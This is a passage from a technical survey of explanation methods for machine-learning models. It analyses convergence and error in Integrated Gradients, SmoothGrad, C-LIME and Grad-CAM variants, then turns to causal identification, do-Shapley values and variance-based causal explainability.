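Doubling the number of steps can also fail to reveal an error. In the example with the kink a third of the way along, the right-endpoint rule gives 0.9 with both 10 and 20 steps. The completeness gap of 0.1 reveals this error, so both checks are worth running. A second doubling also reveals it, because the estimate moves to 0.975.

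The number of steps needed varies widely between models. Liu and colleagues used 64 for their digit classifier and compared each chain's contribution with its value at 512 steps. The differences were at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. For a vision transformer, a much larger image model, they used 512. On images of pill bottles, the gap was 1.8% of the output difference with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. For convertibles, it was still 1.1% with 512 steps. These figures are for scores averaged over a class, so gaps of opposite sign may have canceled, and single images may need more steps.

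Achara and colleagues needed still more points in September 2026. For one question with 128 baseline inputs, they used 512 points for 123 of the inputs and 2,048 for the other five. The mean gap was 0.004 and the largest was 0.025. They checked each baseline input separately before averaging so that errors of opposite sign would not cancel. The original advice to use 20 to 300 points is a reasonable place to start, but it does not guarantee accurate scores.

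### Uneven spacing

Evenly spaced points are inefficient if the gradient changes mostly in one part of the path. Swain and Singhi propose RiemannOpt, which places more points where it changes fastest. It minimises an approximate bound for the left-endpoint rule,

½ Σ |g′(tⱼ)| × (tⱼ₊₁ − tⱼ)²,

where g′ is the derivative of g. They estimated the average size of g′ from 200 ImageNet photographs, chose the points once, and reused them for every other image. For IG from a black image, the gradient changed fastest about a tenth of the way along the path, where the picture becomes bright enough for the network to recognise.

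The table gives the average completeness gap on the InceptionV3 image network, as a share of the output difference.

| Spacing | 16 points | 32 points | 64 points | 128 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 70.8% | 37.4% | 16.6% | 6.6% |
| RiemannOpt | 40.4% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 6.5% |

The gain is large with few points but disappears by 128 points, where both gaps still exceed the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. The paper's claim of a fourfold saving comes from Blur IG, a variant whose path starts from a blurred image. For ordinary IG, the saving was at most about twofold.

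Uneven spacing reduces the constant in the endpoint bound but leaves the rate at 1/k. If g changes only within a tenth of the path, and at a steady rate there, the best spacing reduces the error about tenfold. For x³ with ten steps, it only reduces the error from about 0.15 to 0.13, while the midpoint rule with even spacing has an error of 0.0025. Niwarthana and colleagues point out that changing the spacing on a fixed path does not change the integral, so RiemannOpt converges to the same scores as ordinary IG.

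### Random baseline inputs

Expected gradients, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduced, averages IG over baseline inputs from the training data. Each sample takes a random training example b and a random t between 0 and 1, and computes

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)).

The average of m such terms is an unbiased estimate of the target attributions, which sum to f(x) minus the model's average output over the training data. Because t is sampled at random, the estimate has no quadrature error, and kinks in f do not affect the convergence rate.

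If every term lies between −B and B, the Hoeffding bound for permutation sampling applies here too, with the required number of samples multiplied by B². Each sample takes one gradient. A user can also estimate the error of each score by dividing the standard deviation of its terms by √m, where m is the number of samples.

The drawback of random points is that the error shrinks slowly, at a rate of 1/√m. For the loan applicant with f = x₁x₂ and a single baseline input of (0, 0), one gradient at the midpoint gives the exact scores of 1/2. With 100 random points, the standard error is still about 0.03. Random points make more sense when there are many baseline inputs to average over, because each gradient can then use a new baseline.

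Rankings can be stable even when the scores have not converged. On four test questions, Achara and colleagues ran expected gradients with different sample sizes and seeds. The token rankings had a median correlation of 0.995, yet the vectors of scores typically differed by 16% of their length. The median completeness gap was 0.065, above the 0.01 they had set as acceptable. They used IG with fixed points when they needed accurate values.

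### SmoothGrad and a continuous version of LIME

As the number m of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad converges to the gradient of a blurred model, f_σ(x) = E[f(x + η)], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. This limit can differ a good deal from the gradient of f. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient is 0, but SmoothGrad converges to 0.16 if σ = 1, because 16% of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1.

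Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, proved that a variant of LIME has the same limit. Their C-LIME, short for Continuous LIME, draws the same noisy copies a but records only the model's outputs. It then fits a linear function with an intercept and uses the slopes as attributions. Unlike standard tabular LIME, it has no bins, weights or penalty. The proof has two parts:

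1. Minimising the expected squared error of the linear fit gives feature i a slope of cov(aᵢ, f(a))/σ².
2. The derivative of the Gaussian density p(a) is −(a − x) × p(a)/σ². Integration by parts moves the derivative from f to p, so the average gradient E[∇f(a)] equals E[(a − x) × f(a)]/σ², which is the same covariance divided by σ². This step is known as Stein's lemma.

The theorem that SmoothGrad and C-LIME are equivalent is stated for any function f, but its proof uses integration by parts, which fails if f jumps. Consider a model that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. Its gradient is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, so SmoothGrad returns 0. For an input at the threshold, however, C-LIME converges to about 0.4/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the perturbations. The equivalence therefore holds for ReLU networks, which are continuous, but not for decision trees.

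### Sample bounds for the two methods

For SmoothGrad, suppose the length of the gradient never exceeds G. Agarwal and colleagues show that the Euclidean error is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ C × (G/ε)² × ln(d/δ),

where C is an unspecified constant. Their proof bounds each feature separately, which would normally add a factor of d. A concentration inequality for whole vectors avoids that factor and gives an explicit bound of (8G²/ε²) × ln(2/δ). With ε = 0.05G and δ = 0.05, this is about 11,800 gradients. With the 50 samples that Smilkov and colleagues judged sufficient by eye, the bound guarantees only an error below 0.77G, although the root-mean-square error is at most 0.14G.

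Their bound for C-LIME, with outputs between −1 and 1, is

m ≥ C × d × ln(d/δ) / min(εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖, 1/σ²)².

However, the proof uses the formula for a fit without an intercept, which has a different limit. For a model that always outputs 1, such a fit at x = 1 converges to a slope of 1/(1 + σ²) instead of 0.

A simpler estimator avoids the regression by averaging (a − x) × f(a)/σ² over the samples. It is unbiased, and its expected squared Euclidean error is at most d/(mσ²). The corresponding bound for SmoothGrad is G²/m, which depends on neither the number of features nor σ. Using gradients can therefore require far fewer samples when there are many features or little noise.

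In tests on small neural networks with up to 15 features, Agarwal and colleagues found that SmoothGrad and C-LIME nearly agreed after about 100 samples. SmoothGrad converged sooner, and both methods converged faster when the noise level σ was lower. Their bound for C-LIME grows as σ approaches 0, even though the tests showed faster convergence, and they attribute this mismatch to the bound's worst-case analysis.

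### Choosing the noise level

The model f(x) = x³ at x = 1 shows why less noise can help. Its gradient is 3, and both methods converge to 3 + 3σ². The variance is (36σ² + 18σ⁴)/m for SmoothGrad and approximately (90σ² + 42σ⁴)/m for C-LIME. With 50 samples:

| Noise σ | Shared limit | Standard error, SmoothGrad | Standard error, C-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 0.085 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 3.27 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
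| 1 | 6 | 1.04 | 1.62 |

If the user wants the gradient at x, a single ordinary gradient computation gives it exactly for this smooth model, and adding noise increases both the bias and the variance.

Noise is useful when the gradient fluctuates too quickly to describe the model's behavior over the range that matters. Suppose f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x). At x = 0 the gradient is 11, although the output rises at an average rate of only 1. The limit shared by SmoothGrad and C-LIME is still 7.1 with σ = 0.01, but it is 1.00 with σ = 0.05. With σ = 0.05 and 50 samples, SmoothGrad has a standard error of about 1, because the individual gradients range from −9 to 11, while C-LIME has a standard error of about 0.2, because the outputs fluctuate very little. Increasing σ to 0.5 reduces C-LIME's standard error to 0.02 and leaves SmoothGrad's at 1. SmoothGrad therefore doesn't always converge faster than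 C-LIME, even when gradients are available.

More noise also makes the limit less sensitive to small changes in the input. If the input moves by a distance r, the limit changes by at most 0.80 × Gr/σ. (Agarwal and colleagues print 0.5 instead of 0.80, but f(x) = |x| near 0 exceeds their bound.)

Since σ determines the target, it should match the size of the input changes the user cares about and stay fixed as the number of samples increases. If the scores differ between σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, both runs may still have converged, each to the gradient of a different blurred model.

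## What can be proved about Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM's map is exact apart from rounding, so it needs no convergence proof. But the map may not show the parts of the image that the network used. That depends mostly on the layers between the feature maps and the class score.

### Networks that end in average pooling

Many image networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, average each channel of the last feature maps over all positions (global average pooling) and pass the averages to one linear layer. The class score is then

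f = b + Σⱼ wⱼ × (1/Z) Σₚ Aʲ(p),

where wⱼ is the linear layer's weight for channel j and b is a constant. The gradient is wⱼ/Z at every position of channel j, so averaging it loses nothing, and αⱼ = wⱼ/Z. Before the ReLU, Grad-CAM's value at position p is

Σⱼ wⱼ Aʲ(p) / Z,

which is exactly what that position adds to the class score. The values sum to f − b.

Class Activation Mapping (CAM), the older method that Selvaraju and colleagues set out to generalise, produces the same map up to the factor 1/Z, which disappears when the software rescales the map for display. CAM works only for networks of this kind. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (2026) describes a network that gives each class its own equally weighted channels, so the Grad-CAM map for a class is a plain average of its channels and needs no backward pass.

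### What averaging the gradient hides

Without average pooling, the later layers can treat positions differently. Suppose the last feature map has one channel and two positions, both with the value 1, and the class score f = A(1) depends only on the first. The gradient is 1 at the first position and 0 at the second, so their average is α = 0.5, and Grad-CAM scores both positions 0.5. If the values are 0 and 2 instead, Grad-CAM scores the first position 0 and the second 1, even though the class score still depends only on the first.

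Averaging the gradients can also hide their signs. If f = 3A(1) − A(2) and A(1) = A(2) = 1, then α = (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and both positions score 1, although the second lowers the class score.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, traced the problem to the averaging step and removed it. Their HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own gradient:

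H(p) = ReLU( Σⱼ ∂f/∂Aʲ(p) × Aʲ(p) ).

For f = A(1) with both values equal to 1, this gives 1 and 0.

HiResCAM has a guarantee if the last convolutional layer feeds directly into one fully connected layer. The score is then b + Σⱼ Σₚ wⱼ(p) Aʲ(p), and its gradient with respect to the activation Aʲ(p) is the weight wⱼ(p). HiResCAM multiplies each gradient by its activation and sums over the feature maps j, so before the ReLU it gives each position's exact contribution to the score. After the ReLU, the map highlights exactly the positions that raise the score.

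With more layers, HiResCAM can miss a position that matters because, like the plain gradient, it gives a score of 0 wherever the output has levelled off. Part of the guarantee still holds for any network. If a position has no effect on the output of the later layers, its gradient is zero, so HiResCAM never highlights it.

The two methods can lead to different conclusions about a model. Draelos and Carin show Grad-CAM maps of chest CT scans that suggest a network used the heart and body wall to detect lung abnormalities. HiResCAM's maps for the same scans highlight the lungs. People may still find Grad-CAM's less accurate maps more convincing. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps for ordinary photographs, and for most classes they more often judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object.

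### Positive scores where the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight regions that have no effect on the output. Their network has one convolutional layer with V filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, and draw the filters and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM score at any position p is at least

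(V − 20)/√V × √(h′w′/(16π)) × τ²/(hw) × ‖m‖,

where the feature maps measure h by w before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, and m is the patch of the image that position p covers. The bound is positive unless the patch is completely black, and it applies to the lower half as well.

The expected score is positive because of the ReLU. The weights are random, so each αⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive, and so is the weighted sum of the channels. The ReLU turns the negative sums into 0 and keeps the positive ones, which makes the average positive. This argument works for any number of filters, so the 20 comes from the way the paper bounds the expectation. Without the ReLU, the expected score would be exactly 0. The theorem therefore proves that Grad-CAM does not reliably leave an unseen region blank, but not that it tends to treat the region as evidence for the class.

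The theorem covers only networks at initialization that have a single linear layer after the pooling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that a single final layer has been common since ResNet. However, ResNets use global average pooling, which weights every position in a channel equally, so they cannot exclude half of the map in this way.

The team also tested a trained network. They modified VGG16, which has three fully connected layers, by permanently zeroing the weights from the lowest 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature maps. As a result, the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24% of its area, cannot affect the output. The network still reached 87.0% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 90.4% without this change.

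They then made 100 composite photographs and 100 generated images, each with two animals of the same kind, one in the visible part and one in the unseen strip. The table gives the Euclidean length of the map within the strip as a percentage of the length of the whole map. A uniform map would score 49.

| Method | How it weights the channels | Composite photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
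| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Gradient averaged in proportion to the channel's values | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| ScoreCAM | Class score when the channel masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | Drop in the score when the channel is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | Weights optimised to raise the class score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
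| EigenCAM | Principal components, regardless of class | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every method that uses one weight per channel produced a map with some attribution in the strip. HiResCAM's map had none there, because the gradient is zero in the masked rows.

HiResCAM's map was blank over the lower 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image has no influence on the output. The other 37%, also in the blank area, can affect the output through the upper rows of the feature maps, because each position there responds to a wide area of the image. Enlarging the map to fit the image hides this. Similarly, in networks with average pooling, the scores are exact for positions in the feature maps but not for pixels.

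### What the final ReLU removes

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU to show only evidence in favor of a class, and found that the maps located objects less well without it. *GRALIS* (Fanale, 2026) points out that the ReLU makes Grad-CAM nonlinear. Suppose the value at some position, before the ReLU, is 3 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". Grad-CAM returns 2 for the dog score minus the cat score, but it returns 0 for the cat score minus the dog score, where a linear method would return −2.

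Bilodeau and colleagues proved limits on what can be inferred from feature attributions, but their theorem assumes linearity and completeness, so it does not cover Grad-CAM. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values requires the same two properties, so it cannot justify Grad-CAM either.

Completeness fails for two reasons. In a network with average pooling, two positions might contribute 3 and −2 to the score, a total of 1, but the map after the ReLU sums to 3. Removing the ReLU fixes this. In other networks the averaging step also breaks completeness. If f = A(1) and the values are 2 and 0, the output is 2, but the map sums to 1 even before the ReLU. (Fanale equates the map before the ReLU with a first-order Taylor expansion of the score. That is true of HiResCAM, but of Grad-CAM only if each channel's gradient is the same at every position.)

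The map before the ReLU also depends on whether the user explains a raw class score or a probability. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, shows that if E_c is the map for the raw score of class c and p_c is its probability, the map for the probability is

p_c × Σ p_k × (E_c − E_k),

with the sum running over the other classes k. Subtracting the other maps removes regions that support several classes equally. But if the network is almost certain, every other p_k is close to 0 and the map fades away. In one example, a ResNet-18 recognised an axolotl with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, and the map for the probability failed to highlight the animal.

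### ShapleyCAM

Cai also derives ShapleyCAM from an approximate Shapley value. Its players are the positions in the feature maps, whereas Sarpong and Commey describe Shap-CAM as using Shapley values of channels. The value v(S) of a coalition S is a function of the network's outputs when all channels are set to zero outside the positions in S. To avoid running the network on every coalition, Cai replaces v with a Taylor approximation around the actual feature maps.

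If the approximation uses only first derivatives, a position adds the same amount to every coalition, namely the sum over channels of its gradient times its value. This is its Shapley value, and also its HiResCAM score before the ReLU. Including second derivatives replaces the gradient with

gradient − ½ × (matrix of second derivatives × feature maps).

ShapleyCAM averages these corrected gradients over positions, as Grad-CAM does, while a variant called ShapleyCAM-H keeps them separate.

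For one channel with two positions and f = A(1) × A(2), both gradients are 1 when both values are 1, so HiResCAM's scores sum to 2 although the output is 1. The correction subtracts 1/2 from each gradient and gives the exact Shapley values of 1/2. But for a product of three such values, it subtracts 1 from each gradient and gives scores of 0, when the exact values are 1/3.

The derivation therefore assumes that a quadratic function approximates the network well all the way from the actual feature maps to all-zero ones, and that zero is the right value for an absent position. The averaging step also assumes that the corrected gradients hardly vary between positions. If they vary more than that, ShapleyCAM's scores are not the Shapley values even of the approximate v.

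In practice the correction is often small. Cai compared the methods on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using the layer before pooling in twelve networks. ShapleyCAM beat Grad-CAM on all twelve, but only by 0.05 to 0.15 points on a 100-point score that combines the map's stability and simplicity with how well the highlighted region preserves the network's confidence. The raw class scores are linear or piecewise linear in this layer's feature maps, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. The correction therefore comes only from the log-probability that Cai adds to the raw score, and it shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

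### The case for Grad-CAM

Draelos and Carin acknowledge that Grad-CAM passed the randomization checks of Adebayo and colleagues, which some other methods failed. Its maps change when the network's weights are randomized. *AgroVisNet* (2026) reports the same for a network that recognises crop diseases, where the Grad-CAM maps became almost uniform after the classifier and final stage were randomized. Passing these checks shows that a map depends on the trained weights, but the map can still highlight positions that the network ignores, as in the masked VGG16.

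Grad-CAM also locates objects well, and on ImageNet its bounding boxes were more accurate than those from plain gradients. But accurate localization doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network. If a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map would highlight the water and score badly on localization.

### Vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and represent each one as a vector called a token. In the standard version, an extra classification token collects information from the patches, and only this token feeds the final layer. These models have no convolutional feature maps, so Grad-CAM users have to decide what to use instead.

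*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to adapt Grad-CAM to these models. The map can use tokens from several points in each layer or the attention weights between tokens, and its channel weights can come from the gradients of the patches or of the classification token. For ViT-B/16, a standard model, these choices allow well over 100 different maps. Of 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a similar method to vision transformers, only 26 justified an adaptation or cited work that did.

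Some of these choices cannot work. After the last block of a standard vision transformer, the patch tokens no longer affect the output, so their gradients are zero and a map weighted by those gradients is blank. Wall and colleagues saw nearly blank maps in the final layer for this reason.

Swin Transformers instead average the patch tokens before a linear layer, so the equivalence with CAM holds at the layer before pooling. Cai also tested an earlier layer, at the start of the last block, where most CAM methods did no better than random channel weights. Even where the equivalence holds, attention has already mixed information between patches, so a token's score may not describe its own patch.

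HiResCAM does not always do better than Grad-CAM on these models. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested both methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches in order of importance and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, HiResCAM 0.417 and a random order 0.512. Grad-CAM also did better when they restored the patches in that order. HiResCAM's guarantee does not cover this network, and the result comes from a single model with only 57% accuracy.

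### Choosing a map

For a convolutional network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, Grad-CAM applied to the last feature maps is a sound choice. Leaving out the ReLU also shows the evidence against the class. If the last feature maps feed directly into one fully connected layer, HiResCAM is better because its scores are exact. For other networks, users should test the map, for example by setting the highlighted positions to zero and checking whether the class score falls.

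Grad-CAM is riskier at earlier layers. At the input, it gives each color channel a single weight, so before the ReLU its map is a weighted grayscale copy of the image. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) ran a deletion test at the input layer of a ResNet-18 and found that removing Grad-CAM's top pixels reduced the network's confidence less than removing the top pixels of any other method tested. Anyone publishing a Grad-CAM map should therefore report the layer, the output the map explains and, for a transformer, the tokens and gradients used.

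## Proving consistency for causal attributions

The errors discussed so far all concern a model that the user can run on any input. Setting an input and reading the output is an experiment, so more computing brings the estimate closer to its target. Someone who asks how another year in a job changes people's actual pay cannot change only that year and observe the result. She has data in which other causes also vary, so collecting more of it may make a wrong estimate more precise without correcting it.

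### Why identification comes first

Suppose a hidden variable U with variance 1 drives both X and Y. Let Y = U, and let X = U + noise, where the noise is independent of U and also has variance 1. Changing X does not change Y, so the causal effect of X on Y is zero. But the slope from a regression of Y on X is statistically consistent for cov(X, Y)/var(X) = 1/2, not for the causal effect. With 10,000 observations the standard error is 0.005, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.51.

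No other estimator can do better from X and Y alone. Suppose all the variables are normal with mean 0, and that in a second world X does affect Y. In that world, X has variance 2 and Y = 0.5X + noise, where the noise has variance 0.5. In both worlds X has variance 2, Y has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so the data have the same distribution. The effect is 0 in one world and 0.5 in the other, so no estimator can converge to the correct value in both. Identification means showing that the assumptions rule out such pairs of worlds, so that the distribution of the data determines the effect.

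The slope of 0.5 is still correct as an explanation of a model. A model trained to predict Y from X learns f(x) = 0.5x, so raising its input by 1 raises its output by 0.5.

### The proof in six steps

Suppose X is 1 for people who took a training course and 0 for the rest, and Y is each person's later income. The data now include U, which is 1 for people with a degree.

1. Define the target with the do-operator: E[Y | do(X = 1)] − E[Y | do(X = 0)].
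2. State the graph and the assumptions. Here U affects X and Y, X affects Y, and nothing else affects both X and Y. Both degree groups must contain people with and without the course (positivity).
3. Prove identification. Within a degree group, no common cause links the course to income, so E[Y | do(X = x), U = u] = E[Y | X = x, U = u]. Setting X does not change who has a degree. Averaging over the groups therefore gives E[Y | do(X = x)] = Σ P(U = u) × E[Y | X = x, U = u], and the right side contains no do-operator.
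4. Choose an estimator. The simplest replaces each probability and expectation with its sample version.
5. Show that the error vanishes. Each sample average converges by the law of large numbers, positivity keeps every group growing, and a finite sum of converging terms converges.
6. Derive a confidence interval. The central limit theorem gives the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

Steps 4 to 6 still hold if the assumptions in step 2 are false, as they did for the slope of 0.5. With many variables to adjust for, the groups become too small, so fitted models have to replace the group averages. Step 5 then requires a bound on the errors of those models.

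### Causal Shapley and do-Shapley values

Causal Shapley values explain the output of a known function f, so they only require identifying how features respond to interventions on one another. Heskes and colleagues avoid requiring a full causal graph by using causal chain graphs, which specify an order between groups of features but not within them.

*On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (Jung, Kasiviswanathan et al., 2022) replaces the model's output with the real outcome Y. Its do-Shapley values use v(S) = E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)], so hidden causes shared by a feature and the outcome also affect the values. In the first example above, at x = 1, the causal Shapley value of X is 0.5 for the model f(x) = 0.5x, while the do-Shapley value of X for Y is 0.

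*Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) makes the usual assumptions that the graph is known, every v(S) is identifiable in it, and every combination of values has positive probability. Hidden common causes are allowed if every v(S) remains identifiable. Jung and colleagues derive a separate formula for each coalition, which is a lot of work for 20 features. The 2025 paper instead fits one causal model and computes every coalition's value from it.

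*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) reduces both burdens. It proves that identifying the effects of the d single features is enough to identify all the do-Shapley values. It also uses the fact that many coalitions have the same value. If schooling affects income only through job grade, setting both has the same effect on income as setting the grade alone. In a chain of 20 features where each affects only the next, v(S) depends only on the member of S closest to the outcome, so there are 20 values to compute instead of more than a million. The exact algorithm takes time proportional to the number of distinct cases, which ranges from d to 2ᵈ depending on the graph.

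Jung and colleagues also provide estimators that are consistent and statistically robust. Robustness in this setting usually means double robustness, which the training course can illustrate. Let m̂(U) be the predicted income of someone with background U who took the course, and ê(U) the estimated probability that she took it. The doubly robust estimate of E[Y | do(X = 1)] is the average of

m̂(U) + (X/ê(U)) × (Y − m̂(U)).

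The second term corrects the predictions with the errors observed among people who took the course. If m and e are the true functions, the bias is

E[ (m̂ − m) × (1 − e/ê) ].

The bias vanishes if either fitted function is correct. If both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so when each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4), the bias shrinks faster than n^(−1/2) and becomes negligible next to the standard error. The weak point is the weight 1/ê, which becomes enormous for a large coalition because few people share all the applicant's values.

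### A full proof for shares of variance

Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, carry out all six steps for a different target, which is how much of the variation in an outcome each factor causes across a population. Their scores therefore do not explain single predictions. Their method needs only a dataset, not a model to query at will.

Let W be the vector of factors and Y(w) the outcome a person would have if the factors were set to w. Draw W′ as an independent copy of W. The total explainability of a set S of factors is

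ξ(S) = Var( Y(W) − Y(W′_S, W₋S) ) / (2 Var(Y)),

where W₋S contains the factors outside S. It measures how much the outcome varies when only the factors in S are redrawn. If Y = W₁ + W₂ + E and the three terms are independent with variance 1, each factor gets 1/3. If Y = W₁W₂ and both factors have mean 0 and variance 1, each gets 1. The scores then sum to 2, because both factors get full credit for their interaction.

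For identification, Zhang and Gao assume that the factors are independent of one another and of the potential outcomes, as in a randomized experiment. They also assume Y(w) = f(w) + E, with the same error E for a given person whatever the factors are. Then

ξ(S) = ( E[μ(W)²] − E[m(W₋S)²] ) / Var(Y),

where μ is the regression of Y on all the factors and m is the regression on those outside S.

Randomization alone does not identify ξ, because nobody observes one person's outcome under two settings. Suppose a fair coin decides W, and each person's Y(0) and Y(1) are independent normal variables with variance 1. The coin then changes individual outcomes, and ξ is 1/2. If instead Y(0) = Y(1) for everyone, ξ is 0, but the observed data have the same distribution. Comparing the spread of the residuals across settings can cast doubt on the assumption that each person's error is the same in every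 setting, but cannot confirm it.

### Correcting the estimate and splitting the data

The obvious estimator fits m̂ and averages m̂². If m̂ is 10% too small everywhere, the result is 19% too small. Zhang and Gao add a correction based on the influence function, which describes how the target responds to a small change in the data's distribution. For E[m²]/Var(Y) it is

(2Ym − m²)/Var(Y) − E[m²] × (Y − E[Y])²/Var(Y)².

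For the numerator, the correction amounts to averaging 2Ym̂ − m̂² in place of m̂². Since m is the average of Y given the other factors, the expected value is

E[2m m̂ − m̂²] = E[m²] − E[(m̂ − m)²].

The regression error now enters only as a square. With m̂ 10% too small, the result is 1% too small.

This calculation requires fitting m̂ on separate data. If a model memorised its training set, m̂ would equal Y there and 2Ym̂ − m̂² would equal Y², so noise would count as explained. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data into folds, fitting the models on all folds but one, evaluating the corrected formula on the remaining fold, and repeating until each fold has been held out. The average over folds uses every observation without evaluating any model on its own training data.

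The limit theorem for this estimator assumes that the outcome and the fitted regressions are bounded. It also requires three errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4): those of μ̂, of m̂, and of the estimated joint distribution of the factors. Then

√n × (ξ̂ − ξ) → N(0, σ²),

where σ² is the variance of the influence function for ξ, and ξ̂ ± 1.96σ̂/√n is a 95% confidence interval.

The n^(−1/4) condition can be hard to meet. If we know only that a function of d variables has s derivatives, the best possible rate for estimating it is n^(−s/(2s+d)), so the condition requires s > d/2. With 20 variables, the function needs more than ten derivatives, unless it has some simpler structure, such as depending on only a few of the variables.

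A second version of the estimator uses the independence of the factors to reduce variance. It requires more fitted functions and further conditions, including densities bounded away from zero. Zhang and Gao recommend the simpler version when users are unsure how good their fits are.

### When the effect may be zero

The interval fails at ξ = 0 because the influence function is also zero there, so the normal approximation breaks down. But Zhang and Gao prove that ξ(S) = 0 holds only if changing the factors in S changes nobody's outcome, in which case shuffling those factors among people leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Their test, which is valid at any sample size, recomputes the estimate after each of B shuffles. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled estimates at least as large as the real one)/(B + 1).

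The full procedure runs the test first. If the test rejects, the procedure reports the confidence interval, and otherwise it reports {0}. In a modest sample, it can report a small positive effect as exactly 0, because the guarantee for positive effects holds only as n grows. Reporting [0, ∞) when the test does not reject is safer.

In simulations with three normal factors and the true regressions, both versions achieved the intended coverage over 1,000 trials, and the second had the lower variance. Its advantage shrank with estimated regressions. The simulated outcome contains cubes of normal variables, so it is unbounded and the theorem does not strictly apply.

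They also reanalysed an experiment in which 1,396 Americans each judged five pairs of fictional immigrants with randomly chosen attributes and picked one from each pair to admit.

| Attribute | Total explainability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Job plans | 0.088 | 0.075 to 0.102 |
| Education and profession | 0.058 | 0.047 to 0.069 |
| Prior trips to the US | 0.037 | 0.028 to 0.046 |
| Language | 0.032 | 0.024 to 0.040 |
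| Job experience | 0.016 | 0.011 to 0.022 |
| Origin and reason for applying | 0.016 | 0.010 to 0.021 |
| Gender | 0.001 | −0.000 to 0.003 |

The shuffling test for gender gave a p-value of 1, so the procedure returns 0. Zhang and Gao report three interactions, and the intervals for all three include zero.

The shared-error assumption implies that changing an attribute shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount. A yes/no choice cannot satisfy it, because an outcome of 0 or 1 cannot change by a fraction such as 0.1. The identification formula still gives a lower bound on ξ, and the scores are best read as lower bounds, because the average squared change in people's outcomes is at least the square of the average change.

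### From parameter errors to attribution errors

Other proofs start from a parametric causal model and show how errors in its parameters affect the scores. *What Moved the Alarm Score?* (Takada and Shingaki, 2026) takes this approach for industrial alarms, where engineers have plenty of data from normal operation and little from the incident. It divides the change in the average alarm score among changes in each variable's function (how the variable depends on its parents in the graph) and changes in each variable's own noise. A coalition takes some of these components from the incident and the rest from normal operation.

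Suppose the alarm score is x₂ = b × x₁. In normal operation b = 1 and x₁ averages 1. During the incident b′ = 2 and x₁ averages 3, so the average score rises from 1 to 6. Changing the function from b to b′ adds 1 if done first and 3 if done last, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. The change in x₁ contributes the remaining 3.

The theory covers linear models with a known causal order, independent noise, and scores that are at most quadratic. Regressions on earlier variables then identify the coefficients. Gauss–Legendre quadrature computes the exact Shapley values in time of order d⁴, so only the estimated parameters introduce error. Theorem 4.5 bounds the error in each score by a sum, over the normal and incident models, of

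L_B × (error in coefficients) + L_μ × (error in noise means) + L_ω × (error in noise variances).

Each L is the score's greatest sensitivity to that kind of parameter between the true and estimated values. In the example, the function's score is (b′ − b) × (1 + 3)/2, so its sensitivity to b′ is 2. Overestimating b′ by 0.1 therefore makes the score 0.2 too high.

Because incident data is scarce, the method estimates only how the coefficients differ from their normal values. Its guarantee is better than a fresh fit's if the total change is small, but with enough incident data the fresh fit has the better rate. If the estimation error shrinks faster than the gap between the k-th and (k+1)-th largest absolute scores, the estimated top k eventually matches the true top k.

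The bound is less helpful for choosing a sample size, because the sensitivities depend on unknown parameters and the worst-case version can need many more than d² log d observations to estimate the noise. With 100 variables, d² log d is about 46,000. In simulations with 100 variables and scarce incident data, the method still ranked 69% of the five changed functions in its top five at the largest incident sample, compared with 46% for ranking by the size of the coefficient change. On 16 interventions in a laboratory light tunnel, it ranked the manipulated variable first every time.

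Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, studied a related method for business metrics at Amazon. In their simulations, the method failed when the causal graph was wrong or lacked edges, and about 30 observations were too few even with the right graph. They also object to averaging over all orders of change when only one is possible. If x₁ is known to have changed first in the alarm example, x₁ accounts for 2 of the increase and the function for 3, whereas their Shapley values are 3 and 2.

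### Causal Integrated Gradients

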